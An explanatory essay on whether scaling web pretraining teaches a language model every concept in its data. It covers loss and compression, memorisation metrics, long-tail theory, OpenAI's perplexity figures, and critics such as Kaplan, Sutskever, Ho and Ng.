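# Does scaling web pretraining teach a model every concept in its data, and can synthetic data teach generalisation?

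## What it means to learn a concept from text

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Most of its knowledge comes from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which it learns to predict a huge body of writing, much of it from the web. After pretraining, the model can apply some of the ideas in that writing to situations the writing never covered, but it can only repeat others more or less word for word.

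Researchers disagree about whether larger models and more text will close that gap, and about what to do if they don't. They disagree partly because "learned", "memorised" and "generalised" each have several meanings, and an experiment that answers the question under one meaning may not answer it under another.

### Pretraining and its loss

Developers first assemble a corpus of text. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language model theory, reports that a careful mixture of web text, books, code and scientific articles gives better models than any single source, and that removing duplicate documents improves generalisation. Software then cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a run of tokens, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model's weights (the numbers inside the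 network) to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. Each adjustment is made on a large batch of text and is called a gradient step. In a modest research run, described in *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on 210 billion tokens in 100,000 steps.

The quantity that training pushes down is the loss, the model's average surprise at the next token. For a text of N tokens it is

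L = −(1/N) × [log₂ p(t₁) + log₂ p(t₂ | t₁) + … + log₂ p(t_N | t₁ … t_N−1)]

where p(t₂ | t₁) is the probability the model gave to the second token after reading the first, and so on. Take the three-token text "Snow is white", and suppose the model gives its tokens probabilities of 1/32, 1/4 and 1/4 in turn. The surprises are 5, 2 and 2 bits, so the loss is 9/3 = 3 bits per token. (Training software usually takes natural logarithms, which changes only the unit.) A loss of 3 bits corresponds to a perplexity of 2³ = 8: on average the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

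Suppose further training raises the probability of "white" from 1/4 to 1/2, which lowers the loss to about 2.67 bits. The corpus could repeat that exact sentence thousands of times, or the model could have learned to predict "white" from many different texts about snow, winter and colour. The loss is the same in both cases. Measuring it on fresh text rules out exact copies, but the loss is an average over all tokens, so a concept that appears once in a million tokens barely affects it.

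An artificial language makes it possible to separate memorising strings from learning the rule behind them. *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott, 2026) uses one with 60 tokens in six categories and a fixed rule for ordering the categories in strings of six. A model that guesses blindly needs 35.44 bits to encode a string. A model that knows the rule perfectly, but not which strings were in its training set, needs 20.93 bits. If a model needs fewer bits than that for a familiar string, the further reduction must come from having seen the string itself. Nobody knows the equivalent minimum for web text, so researchers who study real models have had to find other ways to distinguish memorisation from rule learning.

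### The claim of full generalisation

The claim under test is that a model can correctly use every concept in its pretraining data in cases and forms that the data did not contain. A concept here is anything one can know in a reusable way, such as a kind of object, a fact, a relation or a procedure.

Some experiments are meant to test the claim that scaling teaches a model every concept in its data. A failure counts against the claim only if the experiment shows that the concept was in the data, that the model fails to use it in a new case, and that the new case required nothing else that the model lacked. The last condition is the most disputed. A model that gets a long sum wrong may have learned the concept of addition but have no room to write out the steps, or it may need a different prompt to show its ability.

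One well-documented failure is enough to refute the claim that scaling web pretraining teaches a model every concept in its data. It is more useful to ask which concepts models fail to learn, what share of the total these make up, and whether that share shrinks as models and corpora grow. A failure in one small model is weak evidence on the last question. A correct answer supports the claim only if the model had not already seen the case, or something very close to it.

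### What counts as memorisation

The most widely used test of memorisation checks whether a model reproduces a training text when given its beginning. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, call a string extractable if the model, given a prefix that precedes the string in the training data and always choosing its most probable next token, produces the string exactly. For example, if the data contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with those digits, the number is extractable. They tested whether GPT-Neo, a family of open models, reproduced the next 50 tokens of training texts. A tenfold increase in model size raised the extractable share of their sample by 19 percentage points. The sample deliberately over-represented repeated text, so its absolute percentages are a poor guide to the corpus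 as a whole.

The terms have since changed. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) uses "discoverable" for memorisation found by the prefix test and reserves "extractable" for text that an attacker can draw out with any prompt, without access to the training data. The two categories only partly overlap. In one comparison, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) counted 5,628 training sequences that met at least one definition. Of these, 1,799 met both, 3,211 came out only when the model was prompted with their own beginnings, and 618 only under attack. Below, "extractable" has its older meaning of text that passes the prefix test.

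The prefix test also flags text that any competent model could have guessed. To control for this, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2 models, which OpenAI had trained on a different dataset. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and stock phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. So most, but not all, of GPT-Neo's completions came from memory.

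Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, explain the error with Bayes' rule. For a prefix p and a continuation s,

P(s | p) = P(p | s) × P(s) / P(p)

The prefix test measures the left side, which can be high because s belongs specifically with p, which is what people mean by memory, or because s is common everywhere. Given "The murder was committed by", a model may continue "John Doe" because that is the usual placeholder name. They therefore check how probable the continuation is after many unrelated prefixes drawn from the training data, and count it as memorised only if its own prefix makes it much more likely. In the largest OPT and LLaMA models they tested, between 55% and 90% of the sequences flagged by the usual test did not meet this criterion. The share depends on the threshold, and they compared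 the method with a more compute-intensive one on only 50 examples (the correlation was 0.71), so the range is better read as a sign that the share is large than as a precise measurement.

A more direct approach is to delete the text and train again. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models on 33.6 billion tokens and collected the 50-token sequences that each model could complete exactly. They removed every exact occurrence of those sequences from the data and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted sequences. When Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated the experiment with 1,000 sequences, many of them software licences and other boilerplate, the figure was 74.4%.

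Those figures don't show generalisation in any strong sense. Liu and colleagues searched the corpus for a small random sample of the surviving sequences and found near-duplicates of every one. When they deleted every passage that shared five or more consecutive tokens with a target, only about 1% survived, and these tended to follow simple patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. A test of full generalisation should therefore count performance as memorisation if it depends on having seen an item *or a near copy of it*.

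Counterfactual memorisation comes closer to that meaning. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define it by subtraction:

mem(x) = average accuracy on x of models trained with x − average accuracy on x of models trained without x

"Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models" trained 400 small models for each dataset, each on a random quarter of the documents, so roughly 100 models had seen any given document and 300 had not. A document's score is the first group's average accuracy minus the second's, where accuracy is the share of the document's tokens that a model predicts correctly. If the first group gets 90% of them right and the second 25%, the score is 0.65. A news item written entirely in capital letters scored 0.65, and a report about a suspended student scored 0.28. An automated notice about stock options, one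 of many that differ in little but the company's name, scored 0.036, because the models that had not seen it had seen similar notices.

The last example also shows a limitation of the counterfactual score. A famous speech that appears in a thousand documents will score near zero even if every model can recite it, because removing one copy changes nothing. Text so odd that no model can fit it also scores near zero. A low score is therefore poor evidence of understanding, although a high one is good evidence of memory. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) addresses this by sorting memorised text by its likely origin: much-repeated text that models recite, predictable templates that they reconstruct, and rare text that they recollect after very little exposure.

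All of this requires access to the training data or the money to retrain models. Outsiders usually have neither, so they test models on slightly altered questions instead. In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) altered the inputs to eight open models for writing code in ways a person would ignore, and measured how sharply performance dropped. Performance held up well when the models summarised code but was much more fragile when they wrote tests for it. A sharp drop suggests memorisation, though Djiré and colleagues acknowledge that it may also mean the model never had the underlying knowledge.

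### Kinds of generalisation

"New cases" covers several quite different demands. Learning to add from part of a table shows how they differ.

| Kind of generalisation | The training data contains | The test asks for |
|---|---|---|
| New examples of the same sort | Most of the single-digit addition table | A missing entry, such as 5 + 7 |
| New wordings or directions of a known fact | "5 + 7 = 12" | The number that makes 12 when added to 7 |
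| New combinations of known parts | Single-digit sums, and carrying in two-digit sums | 4,825 + 3,917 |
| New tasks | Sums set out as sums | Whether a restaurant bill is correct |

Filling in missing entries is the least demanding of these because the entries already seen can determine the rest. In an addition table, any three corners of a rectangle determine the fourth. A learner that has never seen 5 + 7 can work it out from 5 + 2 = 7, 3 + 7 = 10 and 3 + 2 = 5, because 7 + 10 − 5 = 12. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) formalises this as matrix completion, the problem of recovering a whole grid of numbers from some of its entries. A small language model and a simple matrix-completion algorithm both began to add almost perfectly at around 1,500 examples.

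The rectangle trick works only if the table already has some entry in the row for 5 and some entry in the column for 7. It can't fill in 12 + 15 if neither number appears in the table. So a learner can fill every gap in the table and still have no procedure for numbers outside it. *Too Big to Think* (2025) describes a small model in that position. It solved unseen single-digit problems such as 5 + 7 perfectly. On problems with numbers up to 19, excluding those with only single digits, it scored 0% on addition and 4.75% on subtraction.

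Changing the form of a problem can also make a model fail on a fact it has, in some sense, already learned. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) cites earlier findings that models good at ordinary addition did badly when unfamiliar symbols replaced the digits, or gave different answers to A + B and B + A.

New combinations are harder to test cleanly. Adding longer numbers means applying familiar single-digit steps more times and in new arrangements. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) looked inside models for useful representations of number, such as the remainder after division by 10, which gives the last digit. Better representations did not make addition stable, and accuracy still collapsed as the numbers grew longer. But the paper notes that longer numbers test two things at once, since the model has to represent a longer numeral as well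 as apply the procedure to it. By contrast, Bordt and Pawelczyk replaced 0.09% of their training data with synthetic arithmetic problems, and their model then had slight but statistically significant success on problems needing more steps than any it had trained on.

In a new task, the model must recognise that it needs addition even though the format doesn't indicate this. Sometimes the prompt supplies the missing instructions, for instance by giving a few examples in an invented notation. In-context learning means working out a task from the prompt, with no change to the weights.

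*Semantic Deception* (De Leeuw et al., 2025) treats five-digit addition as a simple task for today's leading models. It notes that earlier studies have found support both for the view that this skill is a rule and for the view that it is a lookup table. Addition is a useful example because its rule is known exactly, so anyone can tell which cases are new and what the right answers are. A model generalises fully only if it succeeds in all four rows of the table, and success in one does not guarantee success in another.

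### Why a long tail calls for some memorisation

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued on theoretical grounds that a model that memorises has not necessarily failed to generalise. He considered classification, where a program learns to attach labels to examples, such as "bird" to photographs of birds. Each class is a mixture of subpopulations, such as different species seen from different angles and in different light. A few subpopulations are common, and the very many rare ones make up the long tail.

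In a training set of n examples, some subpopulations will appear exactly once. Suppose a learner can't work out the label of one of these singletons from the other examples. If the singleton's subpopulation makes up about 1/n of the data distribution, another member is fairly likely to appear later, and a learner that stored the label will probably get it right. If the subpopulation is far rarer, storing the label barely improves accuracy. The learner can't tell from one example which case applies, so the best policy is to store the labels of all singletons, including outliers and even some that are mislabelled.

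Feldman puts a price on doing otherwise:

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of singletons the learner gets wrong)

Here τ₁ is the average true frequency of a kind of thing that appears exactly once in the data. His numerical example has 50,000 kinds of thing and 50,000 training examples. The frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the tenth most common kind is a tenth as frequent as the most common. In this example, τ₁ is about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the training examples are singletons, the only examples of their kind. A learner that does not fit the singletons loses roughly 7 percentage points of accuracy. The lowest achievable error, with ten classes, is about 15%.

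"Memorisation" here means the chance of getting an example right after training with it, minus the chance after training without it. Zhang and colleagues adapted their own definition from this one. The learner stores a label, so the argument gives no reason to think that reciting whole passages is useful. Memorising an example also helps the learner generalise to new examples from the same subpopulation, but only if getting the stored example right makes it more likely to get the others right. Feldman calls this condition coupling.

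The condition about the rest of the data matters just as much. The entry for 5 + 7 follows from the other entries in the table, so a learner that has found the rule doesn't need to store it. But the name of a village's mayor can't be worked out from other data. Web text is full of both kinds of fact, and a model that didn't memorise would learn none of the second kind. How many times a concept needs to appear in practice is a separate, empirical question.

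Some evidence fits the theory. Differentially private training limits how much any single example can affect a model, which makes memorising individual labels impossible. Feldman cites a comparison in which such training reached 98% accuracy on handwritten digits and 82.7% on photographed house numbers, compared with 99.2% and 92.8% for ordinary training. He and Chiyuan Zhang later found that removing memorised examples from image datasets noticeably lowered accuracy. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test the theory on language tasks. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, cites its results as support but describes how far the formal results apply to more typical datasets as doubtful. *Memory Dial* (2026) varied the pressure to memorise while holding a language model's architecture and data fixed, and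 performance on held-out examples stayed about the same. This counts against the view that memorisation reduces generalisation, but it does not show that memorisation helps.

*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2025) extended the argument to new combinations, using a task close to the addition example. Networks took three images as input, each standing for a digit, and had to output the sum. Most of the images were handwritten digits, but ten were unfamiliar characters with assigned values, each of which appeared only once in the training set. The test sums included two of these characters at a time, which had never happened in training. A network that processed each image separately and added the results had a test loss of 0.18 when it was free to memorise, and 2.87 under strong weight decay, a penalty that discourages memorising. A network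 that mixed the three images from its first layer had a loss of about 23 in both conditions.

So the network could memorise a value it saw once and use it in a sum it had never seen. But the researchers had designed the successful networks to process each image separately, and the simplest version also had addition built in. A language model has to learn from the text how to combine things.

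## The view that better prediction of web text is enough

Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, made the case for prediction in a November 2026 post, *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He describes AI development as mostly a simple process. A developer builds a large computer, uses it to train a predictor on huge and varied text, and then applies other techniques to draw out the abilities the predictor has acquired. On this view, researchers don't have to design each ability, because new abilities emerge as they lower the loss.

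Pachocki writes about how to measure and pace AI progress. His argument is the best reason for thinking that pretraining might teach a model every concept in its data, though he doesn't claim this himself. If a model can lower its loss only by learning more of the structure in its text, then a model with a low enough loss should have learned nearly all of that structure.

### Prediction as compression

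Predicting text and compressing it are equivalent tasks. A standard method called arithmetic coding turns any predictor into a compressor. A token to which the predictor gave probability p takes up about −log₂ p bits in the compressed file, so "Snow is white", with surprises of 5, 2 and 2 bits, would take up about 9 bits. A model with a lower loss can therefore compress the same text into a smaller file.

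The next step in the argument is that what people write has causes. A chess commentary depends on the position on the board, and the total on a bill depends on the prices above it. Someone who knew the position or could add up the prices would predict the text better than someone who knew only which words tend to go together.

A model can't do without such knowledge by storing all its training text, because it doesn't have the room. Bordt and Pawelczyk's small model was trained on 140 tokens per weight. If each token carried 2 bits of information, storing the text exactly would take 280 bits per weight. A weight usually takes up only 16 or 32 bits, so the model has to keep something much shorter than the text.

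A rule shared by many examples takes less space to store than the examples themselves. A table of all the sums of two numbers below 1,000 has a million entries, while the procedure for adding and carrying fits into a paragraph and works for longer numbers too. A model that finds the procedure saves space and also predicts sums it has never seen. Weights & Biases, a company that makes software for training models, reports that the team behind OpenAI's GPT-4.5 reasoned that a model that predicts unseen data well must have discovered structure in the data it did see. The company connects this idea with Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that favours the shortest programs able to reproduce the data.

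On this view, models learn rare concepts last. Once a model has learned the common patterns, it can only reduce its loss further by learning other things, and some theories hold that models learn skills roughly in order of frequency. Larger models also seem to fall back on shallow patterns less often. Reducing the loss far enough would then be sufficient for a model to learn the rare concepts too.

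The argument is weakest where it assumes that a model that learns some shared structure will learn the right structure. Solomonoff's idealised method considers every possible program. Real training adjusts the weights in small steps until the budget runs out, and it can settle on any regularity that lowers the loss. The rectangle trick, for example, compresses an addition table very well but is useless outside it.

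Limited capacity favours procedures a model can reuse over isolated facts, such as the name of a village's mayor. If the name appears once in a trillion tokens, storing it will hardly ever improve prediction enough to justify the capacity it uses. Compression therefore gives a good reason to expect that models learn widely shared structure, but a much weaker reason to expect that they learn everything.

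### What OpenAI measured

Pachocki supports the argument with figures that developers rarely publish. OpenAI measures the loss of each base model (a model that has finished pretraining but not post-training) on text kept out of the training data, and reports it as log-perplexity. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that log-perplexity uses natural logarithms, so the perplexity is e (about 2.718) raised to the power of the loss.

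| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation, as in the first ChatGPT |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | Productive use of chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out its steps |
| A later model that he does not name | about 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
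| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Further major abilities, of a kind he says he can't foresee |

In effect, GPT-3.5 was choosing among 2.69 equally likely tokens and the later model among 2.14. Several years of work therefore raised the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token from 37% to 47%. This gain adds up over a long text. A 1,000-token file would compress to about 1,430 bits with GPT-3.5 and about 1,100 with the later model.

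Older models show the same pattern, though not on the same scale. GPT-2 set perplexity records on the datasets of its time and was arguably the first model to write coherent paragraphs consistently. Its successor, GPT-3, could learn a task from a few examples in its prompt.

Pachocki stresses that nobody could have said beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. The pairing of losses and abilities is therefore a record of past results rather than a successful prediction. Other researchers have found more testable regularities. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple (2025) kept the ratio of training tokens to weights fixed and found that a simple power law in the training budget describes accuracy on several popular benchmarks. This supports the belief that scale improves task performance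 in a regular way. But their formula relates accuracy directly to budget, without using the loss, and it describes average scores on well-known tasks, so it provides little evidence about the long tail.

### The faster fall of 2026

The view that better prediction is enough depends on prediction continuing to improve, which it hardly seemed to do for several years. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to the published losses of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast.

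The second line covers only part of a year, so its slope is a poor guide to 2027. Pachocki attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in computing, and a smaller part to AI's own contribution to the work. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, that METR should have treated something close to this as the default explanation. According to gw, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and then its models benefited from two years of research results and unused computing capacity almost at once. If so, the loss may go back to falling more slowly once that backlog is used up.

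Measurement could also explain some of the curve's shape. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reports a concern that the figures may not account for a change of tokenizer (the software that cuts text into tokens) between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A tokenizer that produces fewer, longer tokens makes each one harder to predict, so the loss per token can rise even if the model is no worse at predicting the text. That could have hidden some progress during the flat years. The researcher Toby Ord suspects that the whole shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its held-out dataset is small.

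The recent fall in loss, whatever its exact slope, counts against the idea that pretraining has stopped producing gains. How far it supports scaling *web text* depends on where the gains came from. If better methods extracted more from the same text, then earlier models had not learned all they could from web data. There is some sign of this at Anthropic, a rival developer, which trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, far fewer than outsiders had assumed, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. But Raschka expects some of the gains in pretraining to come from choices such as how much code to include. A model trained on more code will predict code better without necessarily learning anything new about the rest of the web.

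### Open mathematics problems

Unsolved mathematics problems are a good test of generalisation because a model cannot have memorised a published solution. Pachocki writes that OpenAI had been giving its models such problems for more than a year when it moved to the model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76. That model began to produce solutions one after another, some to questions that his colleagues had thought about for years.

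Other accounts from 2026 show how hard some of the problems were. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* mentions one that had been open for 87 years before AI helped settle it. According to gw's thread, the model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, is probably GPT-6.2 Astra or an internal model that shares its pretraining.

These results show that language models can do more than repeat or lightly edit what they have read. Proving an open conjecture requires combining known definitions and techniques in a way nobody had written down, which is at least generalisation to new combinations of known parts. People who knew all the parts had also tried and failed to solve some of the problems.

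The solved problems are much weaker evidence that a model has learned *every* concept. They show what a model can do at its best, but full generalisation also concerns its worst cases. A model could prove a hard theorem and still be unable to use a fact about a minor river that appeared twice in its training data. Pachocki also doesn't say how many problems the model tried and failed to solve, so his post gives no success rate even within mathematics.

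Mathematics is also a favourable case because its rules are exact and a computer can often check whether an answer is right. This suits reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. The model that solved the open problems had been through post-training as well as pretraining. Mowshowitz accepts Pachocki's account of what happened but questions whether it shows that lower loss caused the gains in mathematics. He points out that loss and mathematical ability have improved together in a period when nearly everything about these models was improving. To show that the lower loss was responsible, OpenAI would have to compare base models with different losses after giving them the same post-training.

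### What an average over code can hide

Suppose a concept matters for one token in a million, and a model raises the probability it gives the right token there from 1 in 20,000 to almost 1. Its loss on that token falls by about 10, in natural-log units, so its average loss falls by about 10 divided by a million, or 0.00001. A model would have to learn a thousand such concepts to lower its average loss by 0.01, the smallest step visible in most of Pachocki's figures. It could get the same improvement without learning any rare concepts, by raising the probability of every correct token by 1% of its previous value.

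The choice of test text makes the difficulty worse. OpenAI's figures come from its own codebase, and Pachocki says he chose that code because his company relies on those numbers most. A concept that never comes up in the code has no effect on the measured loss, whether or not the model has learned it. Pachocki calls code a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what OpenAI trained them on.

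A single score for mixed text has a similar defect, because gains in one area can hide a lack of progress in another. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with a benchmark that measures how well a model predicts text in each of 546 English and code domains. It could show, for example, that a model had improved on code but not on text from a particular online community. It would not measure single concepts separately, because each domain's score is also an average.

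Pachocki lists four limits of perplexity as a shared measure, and two of them bear on whether a low loss means that a model has learned what is in its data. One is that perplexity doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. The loss depends only on the probability of the token that came next, while a choice between answers also depends on the probabilities of the alternatives. Suppose a model raises the probability of the right answer from 0.30 to 0.40, and that of a tempting wrong answer from 0.25 to 0.45. Its loss on that question has improved, but it now picks the wrong answer. Good prediction also doesn't require truth, since a model of human writing should predict common mistakes too. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, researchers at Google DeepMind have made the related point that a low score does not prove accuracy.

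The floor, meaning the lowest loss a model could reach, is also unknown. It can't be zero on real text, because some of what people write, such as an arbitrary variable name, is unpredictable even to a reader who understands everything. If the floor for OpenAI's code were 0.6, the fall from 0.99 to 0.76 would have removed 59% of the removable loss, but if it were 0.3, the same fall would have removed only a third. Pachocki expects progress on the loss to slow near the floor while each small gain brings a larger leap in intelligence. That may be right, but it also means we can't tell from the loss how much structure a model has yet to learn.

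His third limit is that laboratories are hard to compare, because they use different test sets and train on different mixtures of data. A partial exception is Microsoft's MAI-2 Base model, which Microsoft measured on OpenAI's test set, with OpenAI's permission and the same tokenizer. It got a loss of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Researchers could use pairs like this to help settle the question, by checking whether models with nearly equal losses, trained by different companies on different text, have learned the same rare concepts.

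### Abilities that the loss does not show

The last limitation Pachocki lists is that perplexity doesn't reflect advances made outside pretraining. Chain-of-thought reasoning, for example, greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, took up this limitation in December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he objects to using it as the basis for a limit on AI development.

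His main evidence compares loss with Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives the figures for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

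GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, yet o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. The difference came from large-scale reinforcement learning, which trained o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly identical losses, but they score 130, 133 and 140. Faisal quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities, not an upper one.

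The table also gives Pachocki some support. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 had the reasoning training that produced o1 and o3, and the one with the lower loss scores 10 points higher. Better prediction seems to help when post-training is roughly similar, but we can't tell from one pair of models how much.

Kaplan also warns, according to IT之家, that developers could manipulate the loss if it became a target. A company could add training text that resembles the test set, which would lower the loss on that test but teach the model little else. A fall in loss is better evidence of learning when developers have had no incentive to manipulate it.

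The scores of GPT-4o and o3 fit two accounts of what reinforcement learning does. Pachocki speaks of drawing out latent capabilities, and Raschka similarly says that pretraining equips a model with knowledge and post-training lets the model access it. If they are right, GPT-4o's pretraining had already supplied most of what o3 needed, and GPT-4o scored lower because it failed to use concepts it had in some sense learned. But if reinforcement learning taught o3 procedures that it had not picked up from text, then predicting the web was not enough.

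Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and concludes that nearly all of the company's progress in that time came from post-training and reasoning. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist finds that OpenAI's rate of progress on the Epoch index roughly doubled in 2024, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. He suggests that the arrival of large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning may have caused both speedups.

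If that training simply unlocked general abilities, progress should have sped up nearly everywhere. Epoch AI, the research group behind the original index, looked for an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models and found one on three of its four measures. The exception was an index built from WeirdML V2, a test that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. A single straight line best fitted the results on that index. Epoch AI says one possible explanation is that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on working under such constraints.

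## The view that web pretraining leaves generalisation patchy

Many researchers think that training on web text gives a model uneven abilities. They expect a larger model trained in the same way to stay uneven, with gains on some tests and not on others. They disagree about the cause. Some think that models learn less from each example than people do, some that the web leaves out most of what people know how to do, and others that predicting the next token is the wrong training objective. The cause matters because if the web is missing something, developers can collect it, but if models learn badly, more data will be a slow and expensive way to improve them.

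### Learning less from each example

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence, made the first of these arguments in November 2025, in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He was puzzled that models did well on hard tests but failed at simple things. A model asked to fix a bug might introduce a second one, then bring back the first when told about the second. His impression fits the results of a test built from real freelance projects, which Jones (2025) reported weeks before the interview in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*. The best AI agent did acceptable work on only 2.5% of the projects. The projects were substantial, and Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, which describes the test, reports that the professionals who originally did them took 28.9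 hours on average.

Sutskever explained the puzzle by comparing two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, solves every available problem, memorises the techniques and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. He said models are like the first student but more so, because developers collect every existing competition problem and then generate more. He suspects that companies also design their reinforcement learning tasks with public tests in mind. A model trained this way would get excellent scores, but if it generalised poorly, those scores would be weak evidence of how well it does other work.

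The story is about post-training, but Patel suggested that it might apply to pretraining too. Perhaps pretraining gives a model its 10,000 hours of practice on everything at once, with no extra effort, without making it any better at generalising. Sutskever replied that it is very hard to work out how a model relies on its pretraining data.

He argues mainly by comparing models with people. By the age of 15, a person has seen a tiny fraction of the text in a pretraining corpus and knows much less than a model, but knows it more deeply and doesn't make the same mistakes. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours every day for 15 years would read about 660 million words. Bordt and Pawelczyk's small research model was trained on 210 billion tokens, more than 200 times as much text.

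One reply is that evolution did much of the learning in advance. Sutskever accepts this for sight and movement, which our ancestors needed for millions of years, but he thinks it explains much less about mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared us. If people learn those quickly and reliably too, they probably have a better way of learning in general.

That inference is plausible but uncertain. Evolution could have given people general abilities, such as handling symbols or following a plan, that mathematics and programming happen to use. A word count also leaves out everything a child sees, hears and touches. Sutskever mentions that human neurons may do more computing than we think, which would make the human advantage harder to copy. He has views on what the missing principle is but declined to discuss them, so outsiders can't test his explanation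 directly. He predicts that 100 times more scale would make models different but would not transform everything.

### Skills that hardly anyone records

A less mysterious explanation is that models do well where they have data, and they have very little data for most skills. In their position paper *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial (2025) argue that models solve tasks by extrapolating from patterns in their training data, and that the prompt directs this extrapolation. If they are right, a model should struggle wherever its data contains nothing close enough to extrapolate from.

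Andrew Ho left OpenAI after eight months because he holds a similar view. According to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data*, he thinks that most economically important skills barely appear in existing datasets. A finished report or design may be on the web, but the decisions that produced it usually are not. Recording an expert at work doesn't fully solve the problem. The recording shows one good way of doing the job, and it is hard to tell whether the alternatives the expert passed over would have turned out better or worse. That makes it difficult to build a training task that grades a model's choices.

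Ho expects laboratories to spend more than $100 billion collecting targeted data. His example is complex bioinformatics analysis, where he puts GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate at about 30%. He is starting a business that sells such datasets, so he has a financial interest in the view that models lack data. He also says that models are inconsistent even at programming, which has huge amounts of public data and investment. A shortage of data explains that inconsistency less easily, unless the missing data is the reasoning that programmers don't write down.

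In *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, a letter to readers, DeepLearning.AI founder Andrew Ng writes that a model pretrained on the whole public web still struggles to write in styles that many editors could adopt, or to use simple websites reliably. To improve a model in one niche of healthcare or finance, researchers may have to find or generate a lot of text about it, then clean, deduplicate and paraphrase that text. To teach a model to use a web browser, they may build many simulated environments for it to practise in. Ng calls this progress piecemeal but expects it to stay rapid.

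Ng treats missing data as only part of the explanation. People generalise to a wider range of tasks than models do after far less practice, and he suggests that they may learn continuously from feedback or represent what they see better than models do. To that extent he agrees with Sutskever. A better learner would need less data for each niche.

### Training on the wrong objective

Han, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*, attribute patchy generalisation to next-token prediction itself. On training text such as "5 + 3 = 8" and "2 + 1 = 3", a model can reduce its loss without knowing addition, by learning that an equals sign follows a plus sign and a number. Predicting the answers might still lead it to learn addition, but it could also memorise them. Most web text gives results without the reasoning that led to them, so Han and colleagues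 expect models to learn many such shortcuts.

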